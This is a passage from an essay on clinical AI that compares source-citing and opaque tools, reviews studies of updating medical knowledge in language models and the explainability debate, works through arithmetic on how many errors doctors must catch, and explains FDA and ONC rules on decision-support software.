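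Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *MedKIT*, compared 12 ways of updating five small models with 283 recent findings about cancer treatments:

| Approach | Accuracy on the updated fact | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Editing weights directly (two methods) | +21 and −9 points | Large losses on related facts and on general ability |
| Further training | +49 points on average | Accuracy on earlier updates fell 20 to 30 points as new ones arrived |
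| Retrieval (best of three methods) | +11 points | Almost none |

Retrieval did not harm the models, but it added little to their knowledge, partly because the keyword search ranked the right abstract in its top three results only about 40% of the time. Much of the problem was in finding the document, since accuracy rose by 20 to 50 points when the researchers put the correct evidence directly in the prompt.

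Retraining sometimes works better than retrieval. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on questions built from current US cancer guidelines. Its accuracy at cancer staging (classifying how far a tumour has spread) rose from 57.6% to 64.8%, and its score on a general test of clinical conversations rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263. Two retrieval systems built on the same model reached only about 60% on staging, and their general scores fell below 0.2. A developer can therefore update a model, but the side effects are hard to predict, while an editor can replace a drug label in the corpus the same afternoon. The retrained model still cannot show a reader where its new advice came from.

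Giving a model the updated document does not guarantee that its advice changes correctly. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and text from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave clinically correct advice in 91.6%, but included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. Typical errors were a dropped condition, the wrong strength of recommendation or the wrong group of patients. Another model graded these answers, but two clinicians found a similar gap when they checked 300 answers from a much smaller model. They judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. Telling the smaller model to prioritise the new text reduced leftovers from the old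 guidance from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, but did not clearly change how often it included the whole revision.

The argument from updating depends on faithfulness more than the other arguments do, since a new drug label cannot correct a dose that the tool took from its training. But if the model does follow its documents, the doctor gets newer advice even if she never clicks a link.

### Finding an error

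When an AI gives a wrong answer without a source, a doctor can check it only against her own knowledge. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) gives an example from a test of AI agents that look up drug information. The question was whether the Orange Book, the FDA's list of approved drug products, includes Prednisone Intensol as a brand of prednisone. Two agents answered no. DrugClaw, an agent built to answer from primary records, answered yes, citing the Orange Book and giving the approval number and manufacturer. A pharmacist with only the answers would have two noes against one yes, but the approval number lets her look up the record and find that the majority is wrong.

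Grounding in primary records did not help with every kind of question. DrugClaw scored 0.51 on 866 questions that needed a single fact, compared with 0.35 for its best rival. But it scored 0.06 on 50 questions that required linking a drug to its biological target and then to a disease, where the best rival scored 0.67.

Catching errors requires a link from each claim to its source, because a doctor with a few minutes will not search six papers to check one sentence. The links can help even if they are not faithful to how the tool produced the claim. If a tool wrote "creatinine alone is enough for the lower dose" from memory and attached the apixaban table afterwards, a doctor could still find the mistake by checking the table. This only helps if someone makes the comparison, and whether busy clinicians do so is an empirical question. Software can do some of the checking, but the fact-checker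 described earlier missed many errors.

Even careful readers can catch only the errors they can see by checking the cited source. If a tool cites only the American label for apixaban, readers who check it won't learn that the European label differs.

### Whether the patient resembles the people studied

Evidence describes groups of patients, and a doctor has to decide whether her patient belongs to the group. In the apixaban example, the footnote about who could enter the main trial therefore matters as much as the dose. Suppose the same woman later needs a spinal anaesthetic, which can cause bleeding around the spine in someone on an anticoagulant. Willson, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the 2025 guideline from the American Society of Regional Anesthesia introduced complex, patient-specific rules on how long to stop such drugs. An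 answer that gave only a number of days would not show which patients that number applies to.

Models seem particularly prone to error when a guideline changes which patients are eligible. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the small model kept outdated content in 3.0% of answers when a guideline had only added a recommendation, but in about 10% when it had widened or narrowed the group of eligible patients. The text the model received included the new group, so a doctor with that passage could have seen the difference.

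Under this argument, the passage shown to the doctor must include the population, the exclusions and any footnotes as well as the supporting sentence. Otherwise, the doctor will see support for the dose but miss the problem. Alu and Oluwadare would also flag studies with large demographic gaps so that the tool can warn the reader. But someone who knows the patient still has to see the warning. The argument is therefore very weak if the doctor does not read the source, since the tool may not have information showing that the patient is frail or missed her last two blood tests.

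### Answering for the decision

The MYCIN team thought that a doctor who is morally and legally responsible for a decision must understand why the program recommends it, and must sometimes be persuaded. People make the same argument about language models. If the patient on apixaban bleeds, her doctor should be able to name the criteria used and say how strong the evidence behind them was. Her family can't judge whether the decision was reasonable if the doctor can say only that the software recommended it.

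Here the source has to support the claim, but the program need not have used it to produce the answer. The doctor supplies the justification by reading the guideline and agreeing with it. MYCIN's designers also wanted her to be able to inspect the program's reasoning.

The argument can also work against doctors. A link on the screen makes it look as if the doctor had a basis for her decision, even if she had only 40 seconds to decide and the article was behind a paywall. If a hospital buys a tool with references but gives nobody time to read them, it shifts blame to its clinicians without giving them much more control. For the argument to be fair as well as true, clinicians need the time and access to read the sources.

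### Tracing harm through the record

A hospital needs sources for a different reason. It may have to work out months later what went wrong. Alu and Oluwadare propose a log of retrieved documents and processing steps, much like those described earlier. It stores patient data only as a hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals later alterations without exposing the data. The log also records changes to the corpus, so an investigator can see which version of a guideline the tool was using on a given day.

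Suppose a hospital discovers in June that a conversion error in March removed the words "at least two" from the apixaban table in its corpus. With a log, it can find every answer for which the model received that table and contact the doctors involved. Otherwise, it has to review every answer about anticoagulants since March, or none. The log only needs to list every document the model received for each answer, including those it did not cite. Similarly, a manufacturer recalling a faulty batch of a drug warns everyone who received it without first establishing who was harmed.

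It is harder to show that the faulty table caused a particular bad dose. An investigator has to know that the model relied on the table, perhaps by running the question again with the corrected version. Alu and Oluwadare expect investigators to "replay" an answer and see both what information the system had and how it combined the facts. A log can show what information the system had, but it shows how the system combined the facts only if the recorded steps faithfully reflect its reasoning. Alu and Oluwadare have not built the system, so its costs and failures are unknown.

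The hospital cannot fill gaps in the record by asking a model what the guidance used to be. Guan and colleagues asked models about superseded guidelines by year, and the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current ones. When asked about each year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 dated the change in guidance correctly in under 4% of cases. To judge a decision from 2023 fairly, an investigator needs the document as it stood in 2023. The investigator can use that document even if the treating doctor never read it, although someone has to read the log.

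### Designs that keep guidelines outside the model

Several teams have tried to recover some of what rule-based programs offered by storing guidelines separately and using the model mainly to read and apply them. *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information* describes a system that answers from European cardiology guidelines and prints quotations from them beside its recommendations. Alu and Oluwadare would go further by restricting the model to verified passages and having a second model check each claim before the doctor sees it. They would first show a short answer with a few of the strongest citations and let the doctor open the rest. Such a restriction needs testing because a model's training still shapes what it writes from a passage.

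*Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for reviewing medical records. The model reads a report, extracts the diagnosis and suggests a guideline, but a human expert makes the final choice. Ordinary software then fetches the guideline. The model turns it into a checklist and compares the report with each item, and an expert reviews the result. The hospital can replace a guideline, or use its own protocol for some patients, without retraining the model.

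The expert had to choose the guideline because GPT-4 suggested a real one for only 12 of 17 simulated headache reports. It then judged 67 of 77 checklist items correctly, and 24 of 31 in a second set of physician-written reports. The samples are small and the models are old, but the errors were easy to locate because each belonged to a single checklist item. A reviewer could point to that item much as a doctor using MYCIN could point to rule 37.

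## The case for judging clinical AI by tested results

People who put tested performance first consider an explanation of a tool's reasoning optional and sometimes harmful. They developed this argument mainly for software that reads scans or predicts risks, before doctors began consulting language models. Some parts of it apply much better than others to tools that cite text.

### Drugs that worked before anyone could explain them

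The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus and no trend over time. They call London a figurehead for one side because so many of the papers discussed him. London points out that doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works. They gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing quite why it helps. London argues that in such a field, the results of careful testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

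Breast cancer surgery is a well-known example of doctors relying on a mistaken theory. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons removed the whole breast, the chest muscles and the nearby lymph nodes because they believed taking more tissue would leave less cancer behind. Trials eventually showed that women lived just as long after smaller operations.

If testing matters more than theory, choosing a less accurate tool because people can understand it leads to missed diagnoses and needless treatment. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, quote London's claim that a blanket preference for simpler models, without an offsetting benefit to patients, is "simply a lethal prejudice". They disagree, but acknowledge that members of two citizens' juries were less inclined to favour explanations over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

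Critics object that AI tools differ from drugs in important ways. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. This is a bigger problem for a service that answers questions, because its developer can replace the model or the corpus overnight, and a trial of last year's version is then weaker evidence about today's. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) instead compare AI tools to radiography machines, which hospitals let only specialists operate because the operator has to know how the machine can fail.

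Test results may also transfer less well for AI than for drugs. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model that outperformed specialists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development. At a hospital in Thailand, the model could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Another paper in the review argues that a doctor prescribing lithium at least knows what factors she is weighing, including whether her patient resembles the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can also compare her patient with the people in an unexplained AI tool's training data.

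Their reply works for a scan reader trained on a documented group of patients, but not for a language model, whose training text comes from many sources and describes no particular population. A cited trial does have a defined population. The doctor treating the 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation can find out that the main apixaban trial excluded people with kidneys like her patient's, but only if something leads the doctor to the trial. For tools that answer in text, the comparison with lithium is therefore a reason to want sources.

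### Explanations that come from a second program

A "black box" is a model too complicated for people to follow. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with one. Developers can replace it with an interpretable model, such as a short list of weighted risk factors, whose formula is also the explanation for its answers. Or they can keep the black box and add a second program to explain it, which is the approach Babic and colleagues mainly object to.

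Suppose a black box estimates a patient's risk of stroke from hundreds of measurements. A second program looks for a simple formula that gives roughly the same answers for similar patients, and reports the factors with the most weight as the reasons for the estimate. This program learns from the black box's outputs, not from what happened to real patients. Its formula can only approximate the black box, since a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. The reasons it gives may therefore have nothing to do with how the black box reached its estimate, and a doctor who accepts them has what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

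Babic and colleagues list several ways that explaining a model with a second program that imitates it can do harm. A change of a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation. After an accident, a wrong explanation can hide the cause from investigators. Doctors may fit the stated reasons into a story they already believe and become overconfident. And if regulators approve only models that a second program can imitate well, developers may have to give up accuracy, especially with images and genetic data. Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to ask for more clinical trials, at least of riskier devices, and to look at how a tool performs when its intended users operate it. They make an exception for rationing. If software decides who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for rules that everyone can see in advance.

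Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in the same year, and recommended rigorous validation as a more direct way to protect patients. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but deny that explanations can justify a decision about one patient. The usual example is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the model. If the map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to the kidney's shape or to something irrelevant in the same place.

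Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study that compared how well seven heat-map methods and human experts located signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped lead the study, concluded in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

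Cinà and colleagues think the objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel, unlike a blood glucose value, means nothing by itself. If a program reports that glucose and body mass index drove a prediction, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense for her patient. This is a fair point about what doctors can understand, but it doesn't answer Babic and colleagues, since a sensible list of factors may still be wrong about what drove the prediction.

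Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* that good performance is not enough. Even a well-validated tool makes errors, and a doctor who disagrees with it needs some way to work out who is wrong. They think explanations help mostly with systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training data, and much less with random ones. They regard explainability as an ethical requirement because they think developers who could provide an explanation and don't are deliberately weakening the doctor's ability to catch mistakes.

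Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that seemed very good at picking out high-risk patients from X-rays, but had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for patients in intensive care. They say explanation methods save time and money by letting developers spot such faults before clinical testing. But the example also supports judging models by tested results, because the model's performance collapsed when people used it outside Mount Sinai. A test at a second hospital would have revealed the problem without an explanation method.

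### Trusting a process without looking inside it

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that looking inside the model is the wrong way to justify trust in it. Suppose a black box A classifies skin cancers, and a program P shows which features of a mole A relied on. If a doctor trusts A because of P, she needs a reason to trust P. P may be just as hard to inspect, so she would need another program to explain P, and so on.

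They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. A doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a tool that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, she can believe the dose without knowing how the tool arrived at it. They take four kinds of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- checks of the output against known solutions and experimental data
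- tests of whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the record of past successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma think doctors need more than belief in a result to justify acting on it. In one of their examples, an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both are putting safety first, and making the algorithm more accurate would not settle which of them is right.

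Véliz and colleagues reply that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine one that correctly learns to suspect serious cancer in people who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may go on overestimating how serious cancers from that area are, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. Doctors can't easily tell that a removed tumour would have been harmless, so Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would expose the problem. A text tool can similarly become wrong when a guideline is revised, but a reader who sees a 2015 date on the source has reason to suspect that the answer is out of date.

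A claim that a tool is reliable also needs to specify which kinds of questions it covers. The apixaban trial tested one drug for one condition, but doctors can ask a text tool about anything. Suppose a tool correctly answers 99% of common questions but only 60% of a difficult kind that makes up one question in twenty. Its overall score is 97%. That figure would badly mislead a doctor asking a difficult question, and she may not know that her question is of that kind.

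In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma (*Response to our reviewers*, 2021) accept that other kinds of evidence can be added to their list. They also say that physicians should at least be able to assess whether an output is reasonable and understand the data that went into it. A kidney specialist may be able to do that when an apixaban recommendation says only "5 mg twice daily". A doctor who rarely prescribes the drug to people with failing kidneys probably needs to see the dosing table, so even this defence of black boxes allows a substantial role for sources.

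### From heat maps to citations

Nobody can check whether a heat map describes a model correctly without knowing what happened inside the model. But a citation refers to something outside the model, so a doctor can check it without knowing how the tool works. If the tool cites a guideline for a dose, she can open the guideline and see whether the dose is there.

Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is a good one. They criticize research on explainable AI for neglecting justification. A heat map is at best an explanation, while the apixaban table is a justification.

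Several of the arguments against explanations are therefore weaker when applied to citations. Durán and Jongsma's chain, in which each program needs another to explain it, ends at the cited guideline, because doctors already have ways of judging guidelines and trials. Babic and colleagues' worry about lost accuracy also applies less, since a developer can attach sources to the output of the most powerful model available. Citations may still lower or raise accuracy somewhat, depending on how well retrieval works.

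Their warning about false understanding still applies if a tool presents its citations as the cause of its answer. It applies even more directly to a reasoning trace, which, like a heat map, is presented as a record of what the model did. A doctor who reads a tidy trace may mistakenly believe she has seen how the model reached its answer.

The warning about overconfidence applies just as much to cited sources. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case in which Watson, IBM's AI system, recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The drug is used only when it has. Watson supported the recommendation with a study showing that the drug was effective. The essay treats the mistake as obvious but warns that explanations like this make wrong outputs easier to trust. Unlike with a misleading heat map, the doctor could find the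 error by comparing the study's patients with her own, but a hurried doctor might take the citation as a reason not to check.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it stops a model from working in new settings or worsens the decisions doctors make with the model's help. On this view, the value of a citation depends on how it affects doctors' decisions.

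### How many errors users would have to catch

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate tool can sometimes be better for patients if doctors understand it well enough to use it properly. They give no figures, but simple arithmetic shows how much better doctors would have to be at catching that tool's errors.

Let e be the share of a tool's answers that are wrong, and c the share of those errors that users catch. If all errors are equally serious, harm is proportional to the errors that get through:

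harm = e × (1 − c)

Suppose a tool with sources is wrong 6% of the time and an opaque tool is wrong 3% of the time. In 1,000 answers, the tool with sources makes 60 errors and the opaque tool makes 30. If users catch none of the opaque tool's errors, the tool with sources does better only when they catch more than 30 of its 60.

In practice, users will catch some of the opaque tool's errors too. A doctor may know the right dose already, or a pharmacist may query the prescription. Let d be the share of the opaque tool's errors that people catch. The tool with sources then does better if

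0.06 × (1 − c) < 0.03 × (1 − d), which means c > (1 + d) ÷ 2

If people catch 20% of the opaque tool's errors, they have to catch more than 60% of the other tool's. The answer also depends heavily on the gap in accuracy. This table shows the share of errors that users of the tool with sources must catch to break even, if that tool is wrong 6% of the time:

| Share of the opaque tool's errors caught | Opaque tool wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 3% | Wrong 5% |
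|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 87% | 60% | 33% |
| 40% | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 93% | 80% | 67% |

When the opaque tool is far more accurate, London's argument clearly holds, because doctors would have to use the other tool's sources to catch almost all of its errors. When the gap is small, fairly modest checking is enough. If the tool with sources is also more accurate, it can let fewer errors through even if nobody checks its answers. For example, if it is wrong 3% of the time, it lets through at most 30 errors in 1,000 answers, while an opaque tool that is wrong 4% of the time lets through 32 even if people catch a fifth of its errors.

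Linked sources help a doctor catch an error only if she opens the source and it reveals the error. If she opens the sources for 30% of the wrong answers and sees the problem in 80% of those, she catches 24% of the errors. About 46 of the 60 errors get through, compared with 30 from an opaque tool that nobody checks. To catch half the errors, she would have to open the sources for about 63% of the wrong answers, without knowing beforehand which answers are wrong.

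Doctors can also reject good advice. Suppose users of the tool with sources catch 60% of its errors but wrongly reject 2% of its 940 correct answers, and each wrong rejection does as much harm as a missed error. The 24 missed errors and roughly 19 wrong rejections total about 43, which is worse than the opaque tool's 30. But people may reject the opaque tool's correct answers more often. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency of people, especially experts, to ignore software that would improve their decisions. Hatherley and colleagues say this is more likely when the software seems opaque. If doctors reject 4% of the opaque tool's 970 correct answers, its total rises from 30 to about 69.

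Errors also differ in seriousness. Suppose 10 of the traceable tool's 60 errors and 5 of the opaque tool's 30 could seriously injure someone. Users who read the sources catch 40 of the 50 minor errors but only 4 of the 10 serious ones. That is 73% of the errors overall, well above the 50% they needed, yet 6 serious errors remain, compared with 5 from the opaque tool. An evaluation based on a single catch rate would not show this.

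All of these examples assume that sources don't make people worse at catching errors. Sources could do so if Babic and colleagues' worry about false confidence applies to citations. For example, if a tool is wrong 3% of the time, doctors who see no references might be wary and catch 20% of its errors, so 24 wrong answers in 1,000 would get through. If the tool gave references, the doctors might relax and catch only 10%, and 27 would get through.

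## What medical device and AI law require

US law exempts some clinical software from medical device regulation if doctors can check the basis for its advice. The European Union has no such exemption. Its AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to help hospitals interpret and supervise them. Neither set of rules requires a citation for every claim.

### The American exemption

In the US, software that a developer intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

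1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
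4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

All four concern what the developer intends the software to do, so a tool can qualify even if some doctors follow its advice without reading anything.

The FDA explains its reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the statute in other ways. After a period for public comment, the US health secretary can remove the exemption from a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

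Under the criterion on images and signals, software that takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart-monitor report and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments can be exempt. Software that makes the diagnosis itself from five consecutive gaps between heartbeats is a device, because it analyses a pattern from the monitor. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result is medical information.

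### What a doctor needs in order to review the advice

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the patient data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of validation studies
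- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The list includes test results, so developers who want the exemption for inspectable advice still have to provide some evidence of performance. But they only have to describe the results. The FDA sets no minimum score and does not review exempt software before doctors start using it.

The FDA also thinks it helps if the doctor can see how the software applied its logic to her patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a guideline's criteria. For the 76-year-old woman who needs apixaban, a tool could show which of the three criteria for the lower dose she meets. The most relevant information should come first, with the rest available on request, so the doctor does not get more than she can use.

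The guidance describes two hypothetical tools that are treated differently because of what they disclose about their sources. One ranks chemotherapy drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, and both use a database of clinical studies and the patient's record. The chemotherapy tool is exempt because it identifies the full reports of the studies, summarises the strength of each, points out the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings from the drug labels. The depression tool is a device, even if its ranking is just as good, because it does not make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies or the warnings.

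A third imaginary tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports its overall performance. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the doctor can't tell which facts the tool took from the patient's record, which variables mattered most, or whether the training cases came from patients like hers.

### Which sources count

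The FDA's examples of suitable sources include published literature and clinical guidelines "with the date or version". Drug information should be current, with its source prominently identified. For alerts about drug interactions, the FDA suggests a direct link to a trusted collection such as DailyMed, the US government's online library of drug labels. A tool that cites only "the apixaban label" would fall short of this.

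Besides public sources, the FDA accepts information that the developer has communicated to the user. Taken literally, this could include the developer's own account of an unpublished study. This standard is weaker than the one Peng and Feng propose.

The guidance is stricter about information that nobody can verify. It refers repeatedly to "well-understood and accepted sources", meaning evidence-backed knowledge that the medical or scientific community widely recognises, such as peer-reviewed papers, guidelines and textbooks. The FDA does not intend to regulate a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report and proposes a diagnosis from clinical guidelines. If the same tool drew on information that could not be verified as coming from accepted sources, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

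### Urgent decisions and advice to patients

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the independent-review criterion, however good its references, because the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review them. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently. It supports this with a single conference paper from 2004, published about two decades before the experiments with language models.

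Several examples in the guidance come in pairs, where one changed detail brings the software back under regulation:

| The FDA does not intend to regulate software that | It does if the software |
|---|---|
| predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | does so for acute back pain after an injury |
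| estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate action |
| recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device, even if it gives the same answer with the same source as an exempt tool for doctors. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some lower-risk software for patients and caregivers.

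### What changed from 2022

The previous version of the guidance, from September 2022, interpreted "recommendation" narrowly, so software that gave a single diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a specific disease, failed the third criterion. This gave developers a reason to list several options even when only one made sense.

In the 2026 version, the FDA still holds that a specific "output or directive" is not a recommendation. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so its developer depends on a policy that the FDA could reverse without Congress.

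The American and European labels give different apixaban doses for this patient, so it is debatable whether only one dose is appropriate. A tool that follows the American label is probably exempt, because the FDA separately lists advice consistent with a drug's current FDA labelling as an example of exempt software. A tool that showed both doses, with both labels, would fit the ordinary meaning of a list of options and would also show the doctor that the labels differ.

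The 2022 version also listed urgency as a reason software could fail the third criterion. The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the independent review criterion, and the correction of 29 January removed two leftover mentions. Some examples still cite both criteria without separating them. This makes little practical difference, since software must meet all four criteria to be exempt.

The independent-review criterion changed much less. A doctor's ability to check the basis for an answer matters more now that the FDA tolerates a single answer in some cases, because she may see no alternatives to compare it with.

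### Why an opaque tool can still be legal

Software can avoid device regulation only if doctors can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that reads scans can't use this exemption. Regulated devices don't have to allow independent review, so if the FDA is satisfied that a device is safe and effective, a company can sell it even if no doctor can follow how it reaches its results. The law therefore allows for both sides of the dispute between inspectable sources and tested results, since a developer can either give doctors the means to check the advice or give the FDA evidence about the product.

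Under the statute, a tool with sources could be exempt, while a more accurate opaque tool would need FDA authorisation. This difference makes sense if doctors catch enough of the first tool's errors, but the statute does not require evidence that they do. Developers also have a commercial reason to add references, since documenting sources and methods usually costs less than taking a product through FDA review.

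Device regulation also doesn't always require the kind of trial that Babic and colleagues want. The FDA clears many devices, often without a new clinical trial, because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Regulators still expect manufacturers to disclose some information about their devices. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles*. The agencies define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it arrived at a result. The principles cover who needs the information, why they need it, what it should contain, where and when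 to provide it, and how to design it around its users. For example, a manufacturer might warn users that some patient groups were missing from the training data, or tell them when an update changes the device's performance.

The principles are voluntary, and the phrase "when available" allows devices whose reasoning cannot be inspected. The principles concern information about the device as a whole, so a manufacturer could follow all of them without attaching a source to any particular answer.

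### A language model that cites papers

The FDA's guidance mentions AI only as one possible method behind a recommendation and does not mention language models, so developers have to apply its general criteria to these products. A retrieval tool has a reasonable case for exemption if it serves only professionals, searches dated guidelines and full papers, shows the relevant passages and avoids emergencies. A model that answers without retrieving sources has a weak case, because the doctor has nothing to review except more text from the same model.

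The simplest issue is image interpretation. A typed question about apixaban doesn't raise it, but if a doctor uploads a photograph of a heart tracing and the model interprets it, that function is a device. One product can therefore contain both exempt and regulated functions.

The criterion on medical information is harder to apply. A tool that searches only guidelines, drug labels and journals is more likely to meet it than one that searches the open web. But every language model also uses what it learned in training, and the guidance does not settle whether that counts as information the software relies on. If it does, no developer could show that all of it came from accepted sources. If only the retrieved passages count, a tool could meet the criterion even when its answer came mostly from its training.

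A language model may also answer one question with four options and the next with a single instruction. Its developer can tell it to present choices but can't guarantee that it will. Traditional decision support was easier to classify because its developer knew in advance what kinds of output it could produce.

Most of the doubt concerns independent review, starting with what the "basis" of a recommendation means. If a tool recommends a dose from memory and adds a guideline afterwards, the doctor can review a justification for the dose but not what produced it. The tool passes if "basis" means the evidence for a recommendation but fails if it means whatever the software relied on, although nobody could tell from the screen that it had failed. MYCIN's printed rules would have passed on either reading. The FDA's interest in how the logic was applied to the patient suggests that a supporting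 document may not be enough.

It is also unclear when a source counts as available. The depression tool failed because its users could not get the full study reports, whereas the guidance describes the chemotherapy tool's reports only as "clearly identified". A link to a paywalled article identifies the report, but a doctor without a subscription can't read it. Some retrieval tools search only abstracts, so their answers may not draw on the full paper.

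Another gap is citation accuracy. The FDA recommends identifying sources, but its guidance contains no measure of whether they support the claims attached to them and no minimum for citation precision or recall. The imaginary tool described earlier, with two bad citations out of seven, might look fully reviewable. The FDA does note that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. Developers could include answers with bad citations in these tests and record whether doctors notice them.

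Validation results are hard to present for a tool that accepts any question. The FDA wants doctors to be able to judge how the software might perform for their own patients, and an average score isn't enough for that. A developer could publish results by specialty and type of question, though even a long table would leave out many situations.

Emergencies raise a similar problem. A tool's terms of use may prohibit emergency use, but a doctor in an emergency department can still type an urgent question into it. The exclusion depends on what the developer intends, and the guidance doesn't explain how to judge that intent for a tool that will answer almost any question.

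General-purpose chatbots are even harder to classify because doctors, patients and the general public all use them. The exemption does not cover advice to patients, but a product may not be a device at all if its maker does not intend it for medical use. The guidance is about software for professionals and does not resolve how to classify these chatbots.

### Source attributes in American health records

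Separate US rules cover electronic health record software, which the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. Hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programs. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) revised the requirements for decision support. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of predictive tools, which covers models that "derive relationships from training or example data" and use those relationships to produce an output. A language model fits this definition even if it cites guidelines.

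Since January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool has had to show users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They include who built the tool, who paid for it, what data it learned from, how well it performs and its known risks. The requirement applied to tools supplied as part of certified software (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026), so it did not cover a website that a doctor opens in a browser.

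Despite their name, these attributes don't identify the sources for an answer. A doctor could use them to find out who funded a model, but not which guideline supports 5 mg of apixaban. HTI-1 came closer to traceability in its rules for evidence-based tools, such as a reminder that follows a published guideline. The attributes for these tools included a bibliographic citation and the dates of release and revision.

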